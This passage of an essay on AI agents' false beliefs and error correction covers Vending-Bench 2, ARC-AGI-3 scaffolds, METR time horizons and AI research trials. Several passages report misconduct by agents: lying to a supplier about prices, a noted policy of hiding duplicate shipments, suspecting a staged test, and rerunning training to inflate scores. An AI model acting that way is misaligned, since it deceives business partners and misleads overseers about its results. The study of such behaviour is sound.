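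GPT-4o mini did worse with 60,000 tokens of history than with 30,000 or 10,000, although five runs per setting are too few to be sure how large the effect is. Removing the daily fee did not raise sales. Without the fee, the agent seemed to get stuck waiting day after day.

### Vending-Bench in 2026

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* extends the business to a full year and adds dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds. It also gives agents better tools for notes and reminders. The score is now the bank balance at the end, so it can't be compared directly with the first version's. These are average balances for some of the models, to the nearest $100:

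| Model | Average balance |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $16,500 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,500 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,400 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,200 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,500 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $9,600 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,200 |

The figures for Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 come from a November report on the leaderboard by the Chinese outlet 新智元, *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). Those for GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 and Opus 5.5 come from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), which also lists a balance of only $35 for the earlier Grok 4.3.

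Early collapses seem to have disappeared among the best models. Andon Labs reports that they use their tools at a steady rate all year, with no sign of decline. In the 2025 version, every model's tool use fell over time. The spread between runs supports this. GPT-6 Astra's average over five runs is $15,515 ± $1,074. If the second number is the standard error, a measure of how uncertain the average is, then the worst run cannot have ended below

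15,515 − 4 × 1,074 ≈ $11,200,

because a lower result in any one of the five runs would have made the standard error larger. If the number is the standard deviation, the limit is higher still. None of Astra's runs can therefore have ended like Sonnet's. For Claude Opus 5, whose runs varied more, the same calculation gives a limit of only about $2,800, so a long stall in one run remains possible.

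Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000 in the year, roughly four times the best score. The balance alone can't show how much of that gap comes from false beliefs. *AutoVend* (2026), a later vending benchmark, similarly notes that final results in general reveal little about why an agent succeeded or failed.

Some false beliefs remain. Andon Labs writes that models "misremember prices all the time". It therefore counts a false statement to a supplier as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context or the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up. Opus 5.5's reasoning and emails show a clear lie, in which it multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged those amounts. The context test is less reliable because agents often overlook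 information in their context, so some of the statements it counts as lies could be honest mistakes.

According to 新智元, Claude Fable 5.2 recognised that it was in a test and recalled details from the original paper. When a supplier went out of business, it believed the closure was staged, and it suspected that customer complaints were test questions. It was partly right, since the simulation does include failing suppliers and unhappy customers. But a staged closure still left it without a supplier, so it had to respond as it would to a real one. Fable 5.2 placed only small orders, missed wholesale discounts and paid about 40% more for the same goods. Andon Labs attributes its low score only partly to its reluctance to take risks.

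Better notes can also preserve bad decisions. Andon Labs found that Grok 4.7 had written in its notes a policy of hiding duplicate shipments. This is misconduct rather than a false belief, but it can persist in the same way, because an agent that rereads the policy may follow it without reconsidering it.

False beliefs have also appeared in a real business. In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had a modified version of Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's office. The shop lost money, and at one point the agent claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, from December 2026, has models invent and run their own businesses. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* that Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece, and that all 15 lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with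 an average loss of $89 and no sales. These losses are weak evidence of false beliefs, because a new business can easily fail to find customers in 77 hours even if its owner has no false beliefs.

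## False beliefs in ARC-AGI-3, and what a different scaffold changed

Some of the false beliefs in the Pokémon games came from what the models had learned in training. The ARC Prize Foundation tried to remove that influence in ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games it released in March 2026. The designers avoided similarities with existing games, so an agent has to work out the rules by playing. ARC Prize also records the agents' reasoning alongside their moves, so a reader can see where a false belief began and what the agent did when evidence contradicted it.

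### How the games work

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes games played on a 64-by-64 grid of cells in 16 colours. Depending on the game, an agent can use up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing changes until the agent acts, and it isn't told what the controls do or what the goal is. Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy introduction, and later levels combine the rules the agent should have learned by then.

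The score depends on how few actions an agent needs compared with people. For each level it completes,

level score = (h / a)²,

where h is the human baseline and a is the agent's number of actions. A cap limits the extra credit for beating the baseline. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level. ARC Prize then averages the levels of a game and weights each by its number, so level 6 counts six times as much as level 1. An agent that completes only the first of six levels, at human efficiency, scores 1/21 for the game, or 4.8%. If it takes twice as many actions, it scores 1.2%.

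In its official tests, ARC Prize stops an agent once it has used five times the human median number of actions on a level. An agent that holds a false belief for that long gets no chance to correct it.

Most people would score below 100%. Ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize considered only games that at least two of them completed. The baseline for a level is roughly the median among only the people who finished it. OpenAI estimates from ARC Prize's logs that the average tester scored 48%.

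ARC Prize published 25 of the games. It uses 55 semi-private games for its official scores and 55 private games for a competition. ARC Prize's technical report calls the public games easier than the private ones, but its testing policy calls them harder than the semi-private ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private games with the same scaffold, so a score from one set can't be used in place of a score from the other.

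### Three kinds of failure

By May 2026, GPT-5.5 had scored 0.43% on the semi-private games and Claude Opus 4.7 had scored 0.18%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 runs of the public games to find out why the scores were so low. ARC Prize wrote a winning strategy for each game, had coding agents compare the models' reasoning with it, and checked the findings by hand. GPT-5.5 did not return its reasoning in the standard test, so ARC Prize used an "analysis mode" that prompted it to explain its moves. GPT-5.5 may have played somewhat differently in that mode.

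The most common failure was noticing what an action did without working out the rule behind it. In the game cd82, the player has to turn a container and dip it in paint to copy a picture. Opus had found by step 4 that one key rotated the container and by step 6 that another poured or dipped paint, but it never combined the two.

The models also mistook the games for ones they knew. GPT-5.5 took ls20, a game about key combinations, for the arcade game Breakout. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* quotes the model guessing that there are bricks at the top and a paddle. Gemini's search for the tea began similarly, but Gemini was drawing on a remake of the game it was playing, while GPT-5.5 had only a loose visual resemblance to go on.

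In the remaining type of failure, an agent completed a level without learning the rule that later levels depended on. ARC Prize's clearest example is ka59, a game with two characters and two target outlines. The player can switch between the characters and has to match shapes and push them into place. Opus wrongly inferred that a click teleported the active character, but level 1 was simple enough for that theory to work, and Opus completed it in 37 actions.

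Level 2 required pushing and matching. Opus now believed it had to click each target to fill it, and clicked in a loop until the run ended. It scored 2.04% on the game, all from level 1.

Opus had some reason to trust its theory at the start of level 2, since the theory had apparently just helped it win a level. Its mistake was to keep trusting the theory after clicks that should have filled the targets did not. A person might have gone back over level 1 to work out which moves had mattered. ARC Prize recommends checking why a level was won, which is a form of self-monitoring.

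In another game, ar25, Opus completed level 1 after recognising that its moves were mirrored. At step 227, in level 2, it discovered the new rule it needed, which was that it could move the axis of the mirror. It then lost track of this rule and turned to theories about punching holes and flipping shapes.

In the same game, GPT-5.5 identified the mirror effect but kept revising its guess about what kind of game it was playing, moving from Tetris to Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi. ARC Prize concludes that GPT-5.5 struggled to compress its observations into any theory, whereas Opus compressed them into a confident but wrong one.

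Both conclusions treat the failures as properties of the models. Three months later, OpenAI argued that the scaffold had caused much of the confusion.

### What the scaffold had removed

OpenAI examined runs by GPT-5.6 Sol, the successor to GPT-5.5. The official scaffold deleted the model's private reasoning after each action, but the model could still see its past moves and the brief notes in its replies. The scaffold also began deleting the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters.

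Under that limit, the history can hold at most 42 grids, because writing out one grid takes at least 64 × 64 = 4,096 characters. Some actions return several grids to show an object moving, so the history can cover even fewer actions. Opus spent 37 actions on the first level of ka59, so if the same limit applied in May, its earliest observations began to disappear soon after it started level 2. Opus could then repeat its theory in each new reply without being able to check it against the moves that had suggested it. By step 227 of ar25, the record of level 1 would have been long gone.

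OpenAI replaced the official scaffold with one that kept Sol's private reasoning and used compaction. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI reports that Sol spent less time thinking before each move, because it no longer had to interpret the game from the beginning, and that it followed more coherent strategies.

This suggests another possible explanation for GPT-5.5's behaviour in ar25. A model that has to reinterpret the game at every move may well decide it is Tetris on one move and Pong on the next. The explanation remains unproven for that run, because OpenAI's experiment used the newer model and the analysis mode may have moved more of GPT-5.5's thinking into its visible notes. It fits Opus's failure in ka59 less well, because Opus kept the same theory for too long.

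Compaction helped here, although it made agents repeat more calls in the DeLoop experiments. The two studies compared it with different alternatives. Chen and colleagues replaced a full history with a summary, so the agent lost information. OpenAI summarized the oldest messages, which the official scaffold would have discarded, and also kept the model's reasoning.

OpenAI's threefold gain came from using both settings together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. Even with both, Sol scored below OpenAI's estimate for the average human tester. Lost history can therefore explain only part of Sol's difficulty, unless the summaries also left out something important.

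### GPT-6 Astra on two scaffolds

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* makes the same comparison on the semi-private games. In September 2026, ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra on its standard scaffold and on a "provider adapter", which preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and uses compaction. It repeated the test at six settings for how much the model reasons:

| Reasoning effort | Standard scaffold | Provider's scaffold |
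|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

On the provider's scaffold, the amount of reasoning made almost no difference. ARC Prize's policy is one run per score, so differences of one or two points between the settings are probably noise. On the standard scaffold, more reasoning generally helped, perhaps because the model had to reconstruct so much at every move.

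The exception is that Astra did twice as well with no reasoning as with low reasoning. Without private reasoning, it may have worked out more of the game in its visible replies, which the standard scaffold carries forward. With low reasoning, it may have done some of that work in private reasoning, which the scaffold deletes.

The top row also helps separate the effects of OpenAI's two settings. The provider's scaffold raised the score by 61.5 points even with reasoning turned off, when there should be little private reasoning to preserve, so most of that gain probably came from how the scaffold handled old history. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher without reasoning on the provider's scaffold than at maximum reasoning on the standard one.

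The provider's scaffold gave better results and cost less. At maximum effort, the test cost $17,332 on it and $26,098 on the standard scaffold. Astra also used 49% fewer tokens and finished about 3.7 times as fast on the provider's scaffold, counting only the public and semi-private games that it solved on both scaffolds at the same reasoning effort.

ARC-AGI-3 does not count false beliefs or repeated actions, but an agent that used few actions cannot have wasted many on either. At maximum effort on the provider's scaffold, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. It may still have formed wrong theories, but on nearly all levels either it must have dropped them quickly or they did no harm.

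### Successive models on the standard scaffold

Scores on the standard scaffold rose sharply too. These are ARC Prize's official scores, from the semi-private games, in roughly the order it published them:

| Model | Standard scaffold | Provider's scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.18% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
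| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | – |

The Opus 4.8 score comes from ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), and the Opus 5 score comes from The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports that in November, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to reach 100%. Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026) gives Astra's standard score in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and Claude Fable 5.2's score in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

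Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, scores that differ in both model and scaffold. TNW made this comparison too and later corrected it. Of the 92.1-point difference, 54.9 points come from switching from Sol to Astra on the standard scaffold, and 37.2 from then switching Astra to the provider's scaffold. The split might be different if the scaffold were switched first, but calculating that would require a semi-private score for Sol on the provider's scaffold, and OpenAI reported its higher score for Sol only on the public games. The headline that Sol beat Claude Opus 5 is similarly flawed, because it compares Sol's 38.3% on the public games with an official score.

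The rise on the standard scaffold is evidence about the models only if the scaffold stayed the same. Descriptions of the scaffold from April to September are consistent. According to the April prompt, a model's whole reply would carry over to the next turn. In July, OpenAI found that the visible notes survived and the private reasoning did not. In September, ARC Prize described a scaffold that carries forward the notes a model chooses to keep. These descriptions don't rule out smaller changes, such as a different limit on the length of the history.

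ARC Prize did spend more on Astra than on GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5's run cost about $10,000, while all six of Astra's runs on the standard scaffold cost more than $26,000. ARC Prize's policy caps a run at $10,000, and its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* counts unfinished tasks as incorrect, so if the cap cut some earlier runs short, their scores are too low. But the cap is unlikely to explain much of the rise from 0.43% to 62.7%, because the recorded runs show GPT-5.5 failing to understand the games, not running out of money.

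Training on similar games is another possible cause. The technical report argues that models had probably trained on data from the earlier ARC benchmarks. On one of those benchmarks, Gemini 3 used the correct number codes for colours even though the prompt had not given them. ARC-AGI-3's public games have been available since March, and a developer could generate many more like them. ARC Prize still treats Astra's result as a large advance in general capability.

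Comparisons between companies are less certain than comparisons between OpenAI's own models. The Decoder reports a dispute over whether ARC Prize tested OpenAI's models through an older programming interface that lacked features already available for Claude. If it did, "the same scaffold" gave Claude models an advantage. The 8.7-point gap between Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra could also be partly chance, since it is based on one run over 55 games.

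OpenAI's stronger models improved a great deal even though the scaffold still hid evidence from them, which suggests that hidden evidence was not the whole problem. One reason may be that Astra wrote better notes, which kept more of the evidence and the model's conclusions available after the scaffold deleted its reasoning. In a game with several moving parts, it used a compact shorthand to record each part's length, the exact click that rotated or lengthened it, and the order of its planned moves. ARC Prize had seen similar notes from other models, but found Astra's more precise.

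### Why ARC Prize kept a minimal scaffold

ARC Prize uses the standard scaffold mainly to give every company's model the same interface. It also holds that a future system with general intelligence should be able to solve the games without special help. A scaffold can contain a good deal of its designers' intelligence, which ARC Prize wants to leave out of the score.

An early experiment supports this concern. ARC Prize hired researchers to build scaffolds for three public games, then tested the scaffolds on the other public games, which the researchers had not seen. In a variant of one game, a scaffold from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%. In another game, the model scored 0% with or without the scaffold. The scaffold had supplied a strategy that helped in only some games.

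OpenAI replied that a test always measures a model together with its settings, even when those settings are minimal. ChatGPT and Codex normally use retained reasoning and compaction, and OpenAI trains its models to work with them. Turning them off therefore tests the model under conditions it wasn't trained for.

François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, largely accepted this. According to The Decoder, he considers it fair to use general settings that are open to every user, but would exclude scaffolds built for the benchmark. He acknowledged that companies would then use different settings, but found this acceptable if they report the settings and the cost. Since September, ARC Prize has published both kinds of score.

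The provider's scaffold is the better guide to whether current agents get trapped in false beliefs, because it is closer to the products people use. The standard scaffold tests the narrower skill of deciding what to write down before the rest of the history disappears. That skill still matters in long runs, where every scaffold eventually has to shorten it.

### Agents that test their own theories

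Neither of ARC Prize's scaffolds makes an agent check whether its theory of a game is true. Several developers have built scaffolds that do, by having the agent write its theory as a program. The agent can then replay its past moves in the program and compare the predicted grids with the ones it saw.

This could have helped Opus test its theory in ka59 that a click teleports the character. A program based on that theory would predict an empty space where the character had been. If the character was still there after the click, the replay would fail at that move in level 1, whether or not Opus went on to win the level. A program that passes can still be wrong about situations the agent has not yet met.

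ARC-AGI-3 counts only actions in the game, so an agent can replay past moves in its program without adding to the count. It can also test a plan there before carrying it out. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026) describes an early agent of this kind, which scored 58.1% on the public games with GPT-5.5 and 41.3% with GPT-5.4. That agent combined several methods, so its scores did not show which ones helped.

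Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, separated them by testing four versions of a Codex agent. All four could write and run code and keep files throughout a game:

1. The textual version described the rules in words.
2. The executable version also had to maintain a program of the rules.
3. The simplification version received additional prompts to replace special cases in the program with general rules.
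4. The verification version also received a fixed format for the program and tools for checking it against every recorded grid.

Rodionov ran each version once on all 25 public games with GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, at two levels of reasoning effort. The verification version came first in all four settings, though sometimes narrowly, and it used substantially more computing resources. With GPT-5.5, the textual version beat the executable one at both levels of effort, so writing a program did not always help by itself. A program can contain the same false belief as a sentence, and the program takes work to maintain. Rodionov added the checking tools and the fixed format together, so the verification version's advantage could have come from either or both.

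Using a better model or more reasoning often helped more than changing the version. With GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, even the textual version completed every public level, using 41% fewer actions than the human baseline. The verification version scored higher and also completed every level at the next lower setting. Sol could therefore find the correct rules without being told to test them formally, provided it had code, files and enough reasoning.

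Another scaffold, Schema, has an agent write each game's rules as a program, test them and plan its moves inside the program. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, report results for Sol that allow a comparison of one model across four scaffolds, all on the public games:

| Scaffold | GPT-5.6 Sol's score |
|---|---|
| ARC Prize's standard scaffold | 13.3% |
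| OpenAI's, with retained reasoning and compaction | 38.3% |
| Schema | 95.4% |
| Rodionov's verification version | About 99% |

The model's weights were the same in every row, so Sol's low official score is weak evidence of what it could learn within a game. The two highest-scoring agents had advantages besides testing. Both could run code, and Rodionov's could take up to 1,500 actions on a level. Zeng and colleagues used a higher reasoning effort to rerun every game that scored below 80, and kept the better result. The public games were also available while the developers designed these scaffolds, and Sol came out after the games did.

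The ARC Prize competition gives some evidence from games the entrants could not see. In June, a Tufa Labs team led with a small open model that plays by writing and running Python. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the same team won the final competition in December with a score of 72.56%. If the winning entry kept that design, writing code to study a game also works on unfamiliar games, even with a model far smaller than Sol.

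Newer models test their theories without being prompted. ARC Prize also ran GPT-6 Astra in a scaffold called PRO-LONG, where it could write and run code. In tu93, a maze game with guards, Astra began with a program for finding routes, then added programs for combat and for the guards' patrols. It also wrote a program that compared its predictions with what it observed. According to the self-monitoring explanation, agents lack this kind of check.

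### What fixed games leave untested

ARC-AGI-3's games are deterministic, so the same action in the same situation always has the same result. One failed prediction therefore shows that a rule is wrong or incomplete, and repeating a failed move from an unchanged position is always a waste. Outside such games, an agent often can't draw either conclusion. In the vending business, a day of poor sales could mean that the price was too high or that it rained, and a delivery missing in the morning could arrive by the afternoon. An agent that abandoned its theory after every surprise would do badly there, and exact replay would reject nearly every useful model of the business.

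The games also give unusually clear feedback. The agent knows when it has completed a level, and it can undo a move or restart at the cost of a few actions. There are no suppliers or customers who might mislead it. People solve most of the games within minutes, so the agent doesn't have to maintain its beliefs through months of simulated time. ARC Prize acknowledges that the games' fixed rules and goals don't represent the real world's complexity.

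Claude Fable 5.2 had the best standard score in November. In the vending business, the same model believed that a supplier's closure was staged, but it couldn't replay a move or go on to a next level to find out whether that belief was costing it money.

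## How repeated mistakes limit the length of tasks agents can finish

An agent that cannot correct its mistakes has to avoid making them, which becomes harder as a task gets longer. Suppose every step of a task has to go right, and the agent gets each one right with probability p. It completes n steps with probability pⁿ, so the length it finishes half the time is

n = ln(0.5) / ln(p).

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time would finish a 69-step task about half the time and a 300-step task about 5% of the time.

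Now suppose the agent repairs a share r of its errors. The length becomes

n = ln(0.5) / ln(1 − (1 − p)(1 − r)).

If the agent repairs nine errors in ten, it can finish a task of about 693 steps half the time, even though it makes errors as often as before. Without repairs, it would have to get 99.9% of steps right to do the same.

### How loops and false beliefs change the arithmetic

The calculation assumes that the chance of an error is the same at every step, that errors are independent, that repairs take no time, and that any unrepaired error ruins the task. The last assumption often makes the estimated chance of success too low, because many tasks tolerate small errors. The other three make it too high for an agent that loops or holds on to false beliefs.

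Loops increase the number of steps an agent needs to repair a mistake. If the agent wasted 50 steps before each repair, a successful 693-step run would include about six repairs and 300 extra steps, and the agent might reach its step limit before finishing. If the agent never leaves the loop, even a trivial error makes the run fail.

A single false belief can cause many errors, so those errors are not independent. Suppose that in 30% of runs the agent adopts a belief that makes success impossible and never corrects it. For half of all runs to succeed, about 71% of the remaining runs would have to succeed. This reduces the task length at which half of runs succeed from 693 steps to about 336. Fixing more of the ordinary errors would help, but it could never raise the overall success rate above 70%.

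The chance of an error can also rise after earlier errors, as it did when models kept a running total.

### METR's time horizons

METR measures the length of tasks in human time. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in the time a human expert needs, that the model completes half the time. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, METR fits a logistic curve to each model's results, using the logarithm of the human time. The curve can be written as

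P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / T₅₀)^b),

where t is the human time for a task, T₅₀ is the horizon, and b controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* mainly covers software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that an agent can do anything a person can do in two hours. It compares the models with someone new to the project, such as a freelancer, who would need longer than an experienced colleague. The horizon also does not measure how long the agent itself works.

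Horizons have grown quickly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's 2025 study, had a horizon of 59 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, partly because METR had few very long tasks. METR had about 230 tasks in March 2026, none longer than 30 hours, according to its *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026).

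METR added much longer tasks in November. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially, and gives a doubling time of four months for the original chart. If the horizon kept doubling at that rate after Opus 4.6, it would have reached nearly 70 hours by December. This is only an extrapolation, and the result ranges from 30 to 370 hours if it starts from the ends of the interval for Opus 4.6. METR's own update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), concludes that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

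The growth rate of time horizons is more certain than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, varied how METR's analysis treats human completion times, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. But a systematic error in the human times, as large as the usual difference between people, would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

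### A constant chance of failure

The philosopher Toby Ord applied the compounding argument to METR's data in Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). He proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task. Its success rate then decays like a radioactive substance:

P(success) = 0.5^(t / T₅₀).

The 50% horizon is the agent's half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks completes a quarter of two-hour tasks. High reliability is possible only on much shorter tasks. The horizon for 80% success is about a third of the 50% horizon, and the horizon for 99% is about a seventieth. METR estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon was 15 minutes, a quarter of its 50% horizon, which Ord considered close enough to the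 predicted third given the noise in the data.

Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents recover poorly from mistakes. The people in METR's study did better on long tasks than a constant failure rate would predict. They completed about half of the 1.5-hour tasks, which implies a success rate of about 6% on 12-hour tasks, but their actual rate was more than 20%. They may have been better at correcting mistakes, though Ord also noted that combining results from people of different abilities could produce the same pattern.

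The time a task takes a human may also be a poor measure of how many chances an agent has to fail. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. If agents failed at a constant rate per human minute, a 30-minute task would carry 15 times the risk of a 2-minute task.

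### Why failure rates seem to fall during a task

Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a model from survival analysis, the Weibull distribution, in which the failure rate can change over time. Written in terms of the horizon, it is

P(success) = 0.5^((t / T₅₀)^k).

When k is 1, the failure rate is constant, as Ord had proposed, and when k is below 1, the rate falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found that k was below 1 for every model. It was between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models and about 0.37 for humans. In February 2026, Ord accepted this finding in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew his earlier account, and put the typical k for agents at about 0.6.

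The difference matters most for tasks far from the horizon. The formula gives these chances of success:

| Task length | Constant rate (k = 1) | Typical agent (k = 0.6) | Human (k = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the horizon | 84% | 74% | 66% |
| Equal to the horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Four times the horizon | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| Ten times the horizon | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

These figures are uncertain at both ends. METR's logistic curve fits the data about as well as Hamilton's curve, but Ord reports that METR's gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long.

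In *5 Hypotheses for Why Models Fail on Long Tasks*, a METR researcher observes that the fitted failure rate falls as a task goes on, and warns against treating human time as a count of an agent's steps. The researcher thinks random failures at each step probably explain part of why agents do worse on long tasks, but not all of it. Long tasks may also require more judgment, more specialised knowledge and better time management. The researcher adds that models often persist with a failing approach instead of switching.

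The failure rate across a group of runs can fall over time even if no agent ever recovers from anything, so a falling rate alone doesn't establish Hamilton's suggestion that agents succeed on longer tasks by overcoming problems along the way. Suppose half of the runs are hard, with a constant 50% chance of failure each hour, and the other half are easy, with a constant 10% chance. In the first hour, 30% of all runs fail. Most of those are hard runs, so the remaining runs are easier on average. Of the runs still going at the start of each hour, 24% fail in the second hour, 19% in the third and 16% in the fourth.

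This explanation is hard to rule out with METR's data because the curves are based on whether each run succeeded, not on when it went wrong. The falling rate comes from comparing short tasks with long ones, which differ in more than length. Hamilton acknowledges that the data cannot separate length from difficulty. METR also avoids long tasks that split easily into short ones, so a ten-hour task is not equivalent to ten one-hour tasks in a row.

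The same selection could hide a rising error rate. An agent might become more error-prone during each run while the average failure rate fell, because the runs in most trouble had already ended. The shape of the curve is therefore weak evidence for or against recovery. Better evidence would come from running the same task many times and marking the step at which each failed run became unrecoverable.

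### Work that lasts for weeks

METR's tasks suit a newcomer, but many jobs depend on what a worker learns after starting. Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, calls the lack of continual learning (learning during use) a huge bottleneck. He argued in an interview, summarised in TBPN Digest's *Dwarkesh Patel* (2025), that models start afresh each session and cannot build up improvements from feedback. On this view, an agent could do a good day's work and still stall on a job lasting weeks, because it would need the same corrections on day 15 as on day 1.

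Patel does not expect longer context windows to solve this. In a standard model, the computation needed to relate every token to every other grows with the square of the text's length. Going from 2 million tokens to 1 billion would make the text 500 times as long and require 250,000 times as much of this computation. But an agent can keep notes and look up what it needs instead of rereading everything it has seen, so the computation required for a longer window doesn't determine whether the agent can learn.

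The essay *Agent economics* connects Patel's concern to Ord's half-life. It argues that the cost of a successful result grows exponentially with task length for an agent but only linearly for a person, and that lengthening the half-life enough will require a breakthrough in continual learning. This argument depends heavily on the assumption of a constant failure rate. On a task ten times as long as the half-life, an agent would need about 1,000 attempts per success at a constant rate, but about 16 under Hamilton's formula with a k of 0.6. Repeated attempts help only if someone can tell which one succeeded.

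The main reply to Patel is that agents can learn by reading and that better models need fewer corrections. Mirtaheri and colleagues found that when agents worked through related tasks, records of earlier attempts helped more than updating the weights did. The rise in horizons from about one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to about 12 for Claude Opus 4.6, a year later, also supports the reply, because neither model changed its weights during a task. In the compounding calculation, halving the error rate lengthens the tasks an agent can finish as much as halving the share of errors it leaves unrepaired, so a model can finish longer tasks without getting better at learning from its mistakes.

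But these horizons don't test Patel's claim directly, because a self-contained task of less than 30 hours gives an agent little chance to benefit from weeks of experience. In a more direct test, Ou and Burnham at Epoch AI had Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro play a complex board game and keep notes on what they had learned. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models had not improved after 30 trials. Notes may help less when an agent cannot tell which of its decisions led to a loss. That would explain why notes worked better in ARC-AGI-3, where each move has a visible and repeatable result.

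Work inside companies seems harder for agents than the benchmarks suggest. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations of METR's chart with internal data from OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The gap could exist because agents lack the knowledge employees pick up on the job. It could also come from vaguer goals or different ways of measuring success, so it supports Patel's argument only loosely.

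### Two trials of open-ended research

Two studies from 2026 tested agents on research projects, which have no clear path to an answer. Few agents got stuck repeating the same failed action, but the agents often gave up on promising ideas too early. In one study, they then kept to a weak plan for days.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a method for improving a model after its initial training. Epoch AI compared their results with a recent human method that neither model had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain after an adjustment for its slower training, apparently by copying techniques it already knew. Fable 5's method brought no real improvement.

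Both agents repeated nearly identical training runs after they struggled to make progress. The transcripts show that both models recognised that the reruns would inflate their scores by chance, and Fable 5 described them as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". The agents had noticed that their methods were not working and responded by making the results look better. This is closer to the cheating METR found on hard tasks than to perseveration, though a simple count of repeated actions might make it look like a loop.

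A later model, Claude Fable 5.1, made nearly the opposite mistake. It tried to reproduce the human method, which it had probably seen in training, but gave up after several negative experiments even though the method was known to work. GPT-6 Astra partly rebuilt the same method and got the highest score of the models tested, but still fell short of the original paper's result. Fable 5 also failed to match that result, even when Epoch AI gave it the paper. Since these agents had the right idea available, their difficulty was in carrying it out.

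Kirgis and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 two questions from unpublished research papers, one about the personas that language models adopt and the other about detecting when data no longer resembles what a model was built for. For each question, Claude had six days, $3,000 for model usage and a separate computing budget to find an answer and write a paper. The original researchers reviewed and rejected both of Claude's papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

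The agents did well on the kind of problem that GPT-4 got stuck on in METR's table of failures. They fixed crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and overcame every technical obstacle except one bug in the scaffold. They did not get caught in a loop of errors they could not fix, although nine of the 11 collaborators who answered the question before the experiment had expected them to.

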